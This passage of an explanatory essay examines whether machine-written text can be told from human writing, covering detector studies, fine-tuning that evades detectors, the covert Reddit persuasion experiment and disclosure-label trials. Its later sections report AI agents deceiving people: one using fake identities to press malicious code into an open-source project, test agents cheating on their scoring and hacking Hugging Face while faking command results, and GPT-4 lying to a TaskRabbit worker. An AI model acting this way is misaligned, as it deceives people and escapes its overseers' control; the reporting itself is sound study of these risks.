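The trade-off is clearest in stories. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, while sixteen from the reasoning model or the assistant amounted to fewer than three. Yet a language model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept the variety, but their stories were preferred to the base model's only about half the time. The reasoning model's stories also became more alike in meaning even as their vocabulary became more varied.

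Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to different causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. The paper also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

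*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the sameness is already latent in base models and that post-training only brings it out. The researchers fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured certain metaphors, such as the river for time. Adding a single example comparing time to a sandwich did not shift this preference, and the model named the river in 48% of its answers. Five to seven copies of that example were enough to shift it.

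The two accounts are compatible because 3,053 lighthouse stories are far more than seven. Post-training seems to strengthen habits that the base model already has, and with enough repetition it can also install new ones. It doesn't always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too varied compared with the target text, and that further training on suitable examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

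### Base models and detectors

If post-training is what makes machine text recognisable, detectors should do worse on base models, and commercial detectors do. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages and had two eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 continue it, a base model and an instruction-tuned one. The table gives the average probability that each detector assigned to human authorship.

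| Detector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

The same comparison with a Chinese model, Qwen3, showed similar gaps. The result agrees with Reinhart and colleagues' counts of grammatical habits and with *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), in which base models matched the range of human English styles better than tuned ones. Davinci-002, the oldest base model tested in that study, was among the best.

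Base models do leave traces, however. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from eight kinds of model, including a base model. It correctly classified 97.3% of the base model's text and made no mistakes on text from models that had undergone preference optimisation or training in step-by-step reasoning. GPTZero and Pangram probably missed the base models because their developers had trained them mainly on text from assistants, which produce nearly all the machine text that customers want to catch. The developers can fix this, and in the meantime base models are awkward for fraudsters to use because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions.

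### Rewards for short answers

Developers increasingly train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and the output doesn't have to read well. Clark and colleagues tested whether such training could produce the dense style they had measured in the leading models. They trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. They rewarded it for getting the content right and, in some runs, penalised it for length. Each sentence could be correctly worded in a longer or shorter way, such as with or without "that".

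With no penalty for length or for drifting, runs ended up using the short wording anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Any length penalty led every run to use it almost always. The models also began dropping "that" in constructions they hadn't practised. But of four unrelated choices of wording, only the one between "the roof of the house" and "the house's roof" shifted, and only when there was no penalty for drifting.

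People are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which helps the listener. A model that always drops it can write grammatical sentences and still not write the way people do.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of compression in a small model. It doesn't establish that one caused the density of Claude or GPT-5.6, whose training nobody outside the companies can inspect. But it does suggest how the gap could change. Earlier training on human ratings tended to reward long answers, so readers might have learned to look for padding. Training on checkable answers could instead produce overly compressed text, which those readers would have to learn to recognize.

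### Closing the gap on purpose

Developers can also remove a habit once people complain about it. Many people came to see the em dash as a sign of ChatGPT's writing, and in November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow custom instructions to leave it out. This made the em dash a less dependable cue without changing anything else about the prose.

Claude Opus 5.5's prose is less dense than its predecessor's. Clark and colleagues point out that developers could reward clear communication directly, but they don't establish that Anthropic did. Users' reports are too limited to show whether the newer model seems more human. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that one person found Opus 5.5's style less AI-like after a day's use.

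A persona prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 convincing in short chats, but for literary prose, prompting has worked less well than retraining. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two methods. For the study, 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style.

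The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt. They trained the copy to turn each summary back into the author's own words. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared human and machine excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the machine excerpt. The figures for prompted models were converted from the published odds ratios.

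| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

Detectors were even less reliable than the trained writers' preferences for identifying text from the fine-tuned models. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. The median cost was only $81 per author, and imitations were no better for authors with more books to learn from.

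The detection result comes from only 30 excerpts, one from each fine-tuned model, so the 3% rate means that Pangram caught one. The detectors were also 2025 versions, and later ones might do better. The human writers were imitating somebody else's style, so beating a talented student's imitation of Atwood doesn't show that a model writes better than Atwood. Still, the experiment shows that assistants' clichés aren't a fixed property of language models, because fine-tuning removed most of them from a model that was already a year old.

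Fine-tuning can also make less literary text harder to detect. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on social media posts. Readers judged tweets from an ordinary assistant correctly 61.2% of the time and tweets from a fine-tuned one 53.9% of the time. Cues that had helped them with the first model misled them with the second. The paper also tested classifiers trained specifically for each kind of text. The classifier for posts that ordinary models wrote from a topic alone was almost perfect, but the one for posts from the most evasive fine-tuned model was nearly 30 points less accurate. So training a detector on the right examples may not always be enough, at least for texts as short as tweets.

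Chakrabarty and colleagues' results also bear on how much market pressure developers will face to close the gap. The trained writers liked a prompted excerpt less the more machine-like Pangram scored it. The general readers hardly cared, and they thought the prompted models wrote slightly better than the humans. If most customers resemble the general readers, training on their ratings will do little to remove a model's recognisable style and might even reinforce it.

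### Judges have improved faster

Software has become much better at judging text. Desai and colleagues ran general-purpose models released since July 2024 on the same 860 documents, asking each model whether a human or a machine wrote the prose and which of them had the ideas. The table gives the share of documents on which each model got each label right, with the four combinations of human and machine work weighted equally. Guessing would get both labels right 25% of the time.

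| Judge | Prose | Ideas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% | 97% | 91% |

In about two years, the best score rose from little better than guessing to nine documents in ten correct. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, so differences in ability could account for about 88% of the variation in accuracy. Ability may not be the direct cause, because more capable models also tend to be newer, and newer models have probably seen more machine text, and more discussion of its typical features, during training.

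A rise in judges' accuracy on fixed documents doesn't show how well they would do against writers that are also improving. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied both the judges and the writers. Fifteen models from 2023 to 2026 each wrote 1,000 texts in plain prose, without headings or lists. Every model then judged all the machine texts and 1,000 human ones.

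The two oldest models averaged 52.0% accuracy as judges, and the eight from 2026 averaged 93.7%, a gain of about 42 points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 99.2%. Texts written by newer models were somewhat harder to catch, but this effect was much smaller. Averaged over all 15 judges, accuracy fell by about seven points, from 80% on texts from Llama 3.3, the easiest writer to catch, to 72.8% on texts from Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest.

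The oldest judges called almost everything human, while those from 2024–25 more often mistook human text for machine-generated text. Most of the 2026 judges made few errors of either kind. Judges weren't consistently better at recognising their own writing than other models' writing, so familiarity with their own writing doesn't explain the newest judges' scores.

The human texts in this experiment came from a public collection, so recent judges may have been trained on them. Desai and colleagues tested for this problem with 200 stories published after their judges' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. This makes the general result more credible, but it doesn't rule out the problem for every judge in the other study.

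*LLMTrace* (2025) reports that one of its trained classifiers did better on text from newer models than on text from older ones, while a second showed no significant trend. This is probably because the oldest models in the test were small open ones, which were rare in the classifiers' training data. How well a classifier detects a model's text may depend more on how much text from similar models it was trained on than on how advanced the model is.

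Ordinary readers have not become comparably better at detecting machine-generated text. Their accuracy was close to chance with GPT-3 and mostly still is. Anyone with a chatbot now has access to a capable detector, but it helps only those who think to use it.

### Human writing moves towards the machine's

The gap would also shrink if people came to write more like models. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reports that Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist, counted words associated with AI, such as "intricate", "showcase" and "underscore", in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026.

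| Field | Before late 2022, per 10,000 words | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics | 1.9 | 14.0 |
| Neuroscience | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The rise in mathematics could be chance, which is evidence against a general change in academic English. But the counts can't distinguish researchers who have picked up these words from researchers who had a model write the abstract. Even in computational linguistics, these words appear 14 times per 10,000 words, or about once every 700, so most abstracts would contain none.

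Speech is a better test of whether people themselves are adopting the words. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported in 2024 that after ChatGPT's release, words it favours, including "delve", had become more common in academic talks on YouTube. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write, so this isn't conclusive either.

Well-known signs of machine-generated text can also disappear. In Mıhcı's data, the share of abstracts containing "delve" fell from 2.75% in 2024 to 0.12% in the incomplete 2026 sample. Newer models may use the word less, or authors may have learned to delete it.

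A word that models overuse becomes less useful for detecting machine-written text as people adopt it and developers train their models to use it less. Suppose the word appears in 20% of machine-written abstracts and 1% of human-written ones. Finding it then multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 20. If people adopt it until it appears in 5% of their abstracts, the factor falls to 4. If developers then reduce its use until it appears in only 2% of machine-written abstracts, the factor falls to 0.4. The word is then evidence of a human author, and a reader who still treats it as a sign of machine authorship will do worse than one who ignores it.

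Mıhcı makes the larger claim that this corrupts detection software too. If a model rewrites a machine draft and an editor accepts it under a person's name, developers later train detectors on it as an example of human writing. Mıhcı founded HumanizeMy.ai, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that detection is failing, but the mechanism is plausible. Developers who take their human examples from before ChatGPT risk flagging people who have since adopted its vocabulary, while those who use recent examples may train their software to accept machine text. The best detectors still rarely flag recent news articles, so the damage looks small so far, but recent examples free of machine text are already scarce in biomedicine.

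A future base model will learn from a web that is partly machine-written, so even a perfect imitator of its training data would imitate a mixture of people and older models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* suggests that davinci-002 may have matched human styles well partly because its training data contained no output from earlier models.

### When the gap would persist, close or reopen

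For readers with no practice, the gap in ordinary text is already nearly closed, so better models can't shrink it much further. It could reopen if a popular model developed a habit so frequent that people learned to recognize it without trying, as many did with the em dash, or if dense prose spread from coding sessions into everyday messages. The gap would probably close again soon, because once the public can name a habit, the developer can remove it, users can tell the model to avoid it, and people may start using it themselves.

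Practised readers will probably keep their advantage as long as most machine text comes from a few popular assistants in their default style and these readers keep seeing labelled output from new models. Their skill would lapse after a few model releases if they stopped editing machine text, and fine-tuning a model on a particular author could defeat it immediately. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, trained writers disliked text from prompted models but preferred text from fine-tuned models to their peers' work.

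Detection software has better prospects with ordinary machine-generated text. Post-training keeps adding regularities to the text, general-purpose judges have improved with each generation, and detector makers can collect samples from a new assistant the day it is released. They can't do this for a private model that someone has fine-tuned on one person's emails. Existing detectors may already be unable to tell such a model's text from human writing, and that would change only if a better judge found traces left by fine-tuning, or if a judge had much more of the text to read.

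Developers would have to reward a model for matching the whole spread of human answers, including the odd and mediocre ones, to close the gap for everyone. They have little commercial reason to do this, because a customer who asks for a story sees only one and wants it to be good. Only someone comparing thousands of the model's stories would notice how similar they are.

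## What happens outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, readers get no warning that a text may be machine-written. In the cases that have become public, many readers noticed nothing. Those who became suspicious often relied on something other than poor fluency, such as an invented reference. Some accused writers whom an investigation later cleared. The known cases are a biased sample, because text that fooled everyone is seldom identified as machine-written.

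### The undisclosed test on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted arguments written by language models, without telling the users. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the procedure.

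1. Software selected posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each at random to one of three treatments. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also got the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. In the third, the writer was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds in the forum before.
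2. The models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
3. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. Nobody got an essay back within seconds.

The models also invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments claiming to be from a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black critic of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The first comment rambles and includes "lol" and "uh". Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that readers wrongly trusted this kind of first-person personal experience as a sign of a human writer.

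According to the researchers, no user of the forum raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The Decoder reports that there were 1,783 comments. If each comment had one reader who could have objected, and these readers judged independently, the chance of a reader noticing and saying so was probably below 0.2%. In the strongest form of the safety argument, each reader had a 5% chance of spotting a fake post. At that rate, one reader per comment would have spotted about 89 of them.

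There are several reasons to discount this silence. The claim comes from the researchers themselves, who wrote it while the experiment was still running. They later decided not to publish their results, according to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Users who suspected a bot may also have moved on without saying so. And Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the account holder, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Some of the comments may have had no readers. But the accounts collected 137 of the awards that posters give to commenters who change their minds, so plenty of people read the comments and took them seriously.

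Spam filters generally rely on details about an account, such as its age and how often it posts, so the shadowbans are weak evidence that the prose was recognizable as machine-generated. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them afterwards, as planned. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company hadn't known about it beforehand either.

### Newspapers and peer reviews

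Newspaper readers have less chance than forum users to object to machine-written text, and newspapers usually don't label it. The 2025 audit that compared Pangram with GPTZero used Pangram to scan 186,000 articles published online that summer by about 1,500 American newspapers. Pangram labelled roughly 9% of them partly or wholly machine-written. When the researchers checked 100 flagged articles by hand, only five disclosed any use of AI. The audit did not study readers, so it does not show how many suspected that a machine had written what they read.

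A figure like 9% depends on the detector's errors. If a share m of articles are machine-written, the detector flags

flagged share = recall × m + false-positive rate × (1 − m)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

m = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The next table applies the formula to a flagged share of 9%, with a range of assumed error rates.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True machine-written share |
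|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.01% | 9.3% |
| 97% | 1% | 8.3% |
| 97% | 5% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 18% |

The first row is close to what the best detectors achieve on unedited text. The last row is a reasonable guess for a newsroom where journalists heavily rewrite a model's output, and it doubles the estimate. Since nobody knows how much rewriting goes on, the true share could be well above 9%. It is less likely to be far below 9%, because the false-positive rate would have to be much higher than tests of Pangram have found.

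Two detectors can also flag almost the same share of articles while disagreeing about which ones. If GPTZero had disagreed with Pangram across the whole audit at the same rates as in the samples used to compare them, it would have flagged 8.9% of the articles, almost the same share as Pangram. But a fifth of its flags would have been on articles that Pangram had passed. The estimate of the overall share is therefore more trustworthy than a list of newspapers that published machine-generated articles.

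The best-known estimate for peer reviews avoids judging individual documents. Weixin Liang and colleagues, who had earlier exposed detectors' false flags on learners' essays, published it in 2024. They compared the words in reviews for four AI conferences with those in two reference collections, one of reviews from before ChatGPT and one of reviews that they had a model write. Suppose a word appears in 2% of the human sentences, 12% of the model's and 3% of the sentences in new reviews. The machine share of the new sentences is then

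(3 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 10%

These figures are invented. The researchers combined many words to get a steadier estimate. They concluded that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in the reviews. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

An advantage of this method is that no individual reviewer gets accused. But it assumes that people's own vocabulary hasn't changed since ChatGPT appeared, and recorded talks give some reason to doubt that. If people now used the word in the example in 2.5% of their own sentences, the machine share would be only about 5%.

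Some recipients of machine-written reviews did notice. In late 2025, researchers with papers under review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, complained online about long, vague reviews that cited papers that didn't exist. Pangram, which sells detection software and so benefits from a high number, then scanned about 76,000 of the conference's reviews and labelled 21% of them fully machine-written, as Nature reported that November. But the researchers had complained before the scan, and they had an unusual incentive to read closely because the reviews would decide whether their papers got in. They complained mostly about content, such as made-up citations, which read as smoothly as real ones.

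### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's volunteer editors are the best example of readers catching machine-generated text outside the laboratory. They read a lot of it, discuss it and can check its sources. In 2023 some of them founded a project to clean it up. Ilyas Lebleu, one of the founders, has said that they had noticed a pattern of unnatural writing that seemed to be linked to ChatGPT. This supports the fluency argument, since the wording first made them suspicious.

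In August 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets editors nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, without the usual discussion, which can take a week. During the debate, one reviewer said he was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". The rule applies to articles with blatant signs that nobody checked the output, such as references that don't exist or phrases meant for the chatbot's user, like "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Editors also keep a public guide to subtler signs, including too many em dashes, overuse of "moreover" and promotional words like "breathtaking". These can raise suspicion but aren't enough by themselves for speedy deletion.

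In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for copy-editing one's own writing and translating articles from Wikipedias in other languages. Their main complaint was that the generated text often breaks Wikipedia's core content rules, for example by making claims that its sources don't support. An article with false references breaks those rules however fluent it is.

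Anyone enforcing the ban still has to recognise machine-generated text. A tool that the English Wikipedia switched on by default in September 2026 warns people when they paste in text that carries hidden data from a chatbot. Because the tool checks for this data and not the quality of the prose, it works even on flawless writing, but it is useless against someone who retypes the text or strips the data out.

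The amount of machine-generated text that gets past the editors is uncertain. Princeton researchers estimated in 2024 that about 5% of some 3,000 articles created that August involved AI. They set their detectors to flag 1% of articles written before such models were in wide use. If that error rate carried over to the new articles, roughly one flag in five was wrong. The flagged articles were often innocuous, though some promoted businesses or political interests.

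### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Unlike Wikipedia's editors, who can check references, readers of fiction usually have only the style to judge by. In 2026 this led to a public accusation over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to The Free Press, the prize's readers and judges had narrowed 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. At least seven people had read each winning story by the time Granta published it.

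On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, posted that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove", looked "100% AI generated". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) found similar threads on Reddit and X. Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026) reports that other people then ran passages through detectors, and that some were suspicious of the author's photograph. According to Digital Trends, readers flagged three of the five winning stories, and a detection tool's results supported their suspicions.

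AInauten's *Short story accused of being AI-written wins overall Commonwealth prize* reports that the accusers pointed to highly polished phrasing, lists of three and repeated "not X, but Y" constructions. AI assistants overuse such devices, but so do many people. Polish is especially weak evidence of AI writing in a prize-winning story, because the judges had searched nearly 8,000 stories for it.

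The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. It decided against using detectors, partly because of concerns about consent and the ownership of unpublished work, and partly because it didn't think they could provide conclusive evidence. Its staff instead asked the regional winners how they had written their stories, and checked their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), the director-general, Razmi Farook, announced that the Foundation was satisfied no winner had used AI to write a story. The Caribbean winner later won the overall prize.

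If the Foundation is right, the online readers were wrong about all three stories they accused. Drafts and time stamps are better evidence than style because they come from the writing process. The detector result is harder to explain, because a tool with the error rates of the best commercial products would almost never flag three human-written stories out of five. This one was probably much less reliable on literary fiction. Otherwise, the review missed something, and there is no public evidence of what that might be.

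### Influence operations

The safety argument depends most on catching propagandists. When developers catch them, they mostly do it through their access to the customer's account and requests. A request for fifty political comments in fifty different voices looks suspicious before anyone reads the comments.

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on social media. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a real person's post. The operators told the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm, so they evidently expected some accusations, but this doesn't show how often readers made them. Anthropic's investigators found such misuse with software that searches large numbers of conversations for suspicious patterns.

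OpenAI's June 2025 report describes an operation, probably Chinese, that posted on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. Its operators used ChatGPT to write both comments and the replies to them, so that a post seemed to have started a conversation. They also used it to write internal performance reviews. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of a covert campaign against the government's critics. Investigators matched the descriptions to real activity online. Other tools had produced much of the campaign's content, so reading the output of OpenAI's own models wouldn't have been enough to find it.

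Text sometimes gives an operation away. In its first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI named a Russian operation on Telegram "Bad Grammar" after its ungrammatical English. One of the operation's accounts had posted a model's explanation of why it couldn't play its assigned character. Few examples could support the fluency argument better, but a moderately careful operator would have deleted the comment.

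These reports cover only operations that used the developer's own service. A propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no account for a developer to inspect. The platform can then look only at how the fake accounts behave and what they post.

### An agent that argued with a student

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted deceptively although nobody had told it to. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running the model as an agent, meaning that it worked through a long task on its own. The task was a cybersecurity exercise, for which AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards.

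AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the code and posted a public warning. Writing under a false name, the agent insisted that the code was harmless. It then created a second identity, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first and press the project's maintainer to accept the change.

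Demir didn't realise he was arguing with a machine. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters (2026), adding that he hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers. The two accounts' explanations made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and having Claude help him assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

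The maintainer rejected the code "for security reasons". It is unknown whether he recognised that a machine had written it, because his stated reason doesn't mention one and Reuters couldn't reach him. The code was malicious, which was a good reason to reject it whoever wrote it. AISI lists "caution around AI-generated code" among the things that limited the damage, but it doesn't identify anyone who had worked out that the agent was an AI.

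AISI found out on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Neither AISI nor the student, who noticed the code, relied on the prose. The safety argument holds that one alert reader can warn everyone else. One reader did so in this case, but the agent responded by fabricating a second opinion against him.

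In a milder precedent from 2023, evaluators testing GPT-4 before its release had it try to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The evaluators had helped with several steps, so GPT-4 was far from acting independently. Still, the worker became suspicious because the request was odd, since few people need to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA, and a plausible excuse was enough to overcome that suspicion.

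### What field evidence leaves out

Each of these cases became known because a reader noticed something, an investigator had inside information, or the people responsible disclosed what they had done, as the Zurich researchers, AISI and GPT-4's evaluators did. A fraudster whose messages work has no reason to disclose them, so public examples overstate how often people catch machine text.

The fake posts that readers expose probably make machine text look clumsier than it is. Suppose that models write 1,000 fake posts, 100 clumsy and 900 fluent, and that readers expose half of the clumsy ones and 1% of the fluent ones. That makes 50 clumsy posts and 9 fluent ones. Someone who had seen only the exposed posts would think that 85% of machine text was clumsy, when the true figure was 10%. This may be one reason people find the fluency argument persuasive.

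False accusations are hard to count for a different reason. The Commonwealth winners had drafts and an institution willing to spend a month examining them, but someone accused of being a bot in a comment section usually has neither. Even researchers face this problem with recent news articles because, as Desai and colleagues point out, nobody can independently verify their authorship.

Field evidence can show that people sometimes miss machine text and sometimes wrongly accuse a human writer, but it can't be used to measure recall or the false-positive rate reliably. To measure those, someone who knows who wrote each text would have to publish machine and human writing side by side, without warning readers, and record how they react. The Zurich team came close to doing this. The forum's moderators said afterwards that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

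## Whether being recognised as a machine prevents harm

Recognising a machine can prevent a harm only if the harm depends on the machine passing for a person. Some frauds do, but many other harms don't, so the third claim in the safety argument may hold only for some harms.

### Which harms need a disguise

Impersonation works only while the reader believes that the claimed sender, such as their sister, wrote the message. Romance fraud, in which a scammer builds an affectionate relationship and then asks for money, also largely depends on the victim believing that they are talking to a person, because most people wouldn't knowingly send their savings to a program. Fake grassroots support depends on a similar belief. Five hundred comments that appear to come from worried parents suggest a popular cause only if readers don't know that one program wrote them all.

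Even in these cases, recognition removes only part of the harm. A false but alarming statistic in one of the five hundred comments may still frighten a reader who has worked out that a machine wrote the comment.

Other harms don't depend on people mistaking a machine for a human. A political campaign can disclose that its chatbot is a machine and still change votes. Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon already knows that a machine is answering, and the instructions can be correct even if the English is stilted. Computer intrusion often involves no human reader.

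### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, produced it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

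OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat, and one of them set up a shared message board. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. On 11 July, the agents got their own code running on Hugging Face's servers.

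The agents' messages looked nothing like human prose. Many were capitalised words joined by underscores, such as "TASK_IMPOSSIBLE_NOSB_BUT_RESEARCHING". Anyone could have recognised them as machine output, but the attack didn't depend on their passing as human. The people running the test already knew that the agents were machines, but they also needed to know what the agents were doing. OpenAI wasn't aware of the hacking, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

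Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He describes a typical example of the worst cases, in which an agent proposed a malicious change to some code and wrote a description that hid what the code did. A reviewer who knew that a machine had written the description would still have had to read the code to learn what it did.

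The investigation covered about a week of activity. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They may therefore have missed other attempts to deceive people. The transcripts themselves were not entirely reliable either, because agents had faked the results of commands in at least 96 of them, though METR saw only small tests of this. Reading what an agent writes is a better safeguard than recognising that a machine wrote it, but the agent may be able to tamper with the text.

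### Persuasion with the label on

Experiments with labels test the third claim directly, because the label tells readers that a machine wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) used four messages written by GPT-4o, each in favour of a little-discussed policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message and rated their support for the policy before and after. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about who wrote it.

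Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made almost no difference. About 95% of those who saw the label believed it. Many of them would not otherwise have thought so, since only 31% of people shown no label thought AI had written the message. The experiment can't rule out that the label made the message slightly less persuasive, but any reduction was probably less than a fifth of the effect. There was some sign that older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

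*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar test in live conversation, in which 1,500 British adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The third saw both, plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

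A third experiment was about personal advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, while others saw stronger warnings or none.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Change in influence compared with no disclosure |
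|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI wrote the message | +0.1 points (−1.7 to +2.0) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is AI | +0.1 points (−2.0 to +2.1) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is AI, plus its aim and instructions | −6.8 points (−9.2 to −4.4) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot is AI | −0.05 standard deviations (−0.15 to +0.06) in how far people thought they were in the right |

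The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, except for the 90% interval in the second row.

In the British experiment, 98–99% of people in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen an AI label. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when someone who believed they were talking to a human learns the truth. But it provides more direct evidence against the third claim, because the chatbot shifted the opinions of people who saw no label by 12.6 points, even though nearly all of them recognised it as a machine.

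When people learned the chatbot's aim, its effect fell by roughly half. People don't learn this by recognising machine prose, because a chatbot without such an aim may write in the same style. Disclosing the aim doesn't always work. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside those products didn't make its influence apparent to shoppers. When Ibrahim and colleagues warned people that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, people trusted it less but didn't reliably change their view of the conflict.

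Some evidence favours labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. But people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds because of it. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of political messages didn't necessarily match their effects, so they measured opinions before and after people read them.

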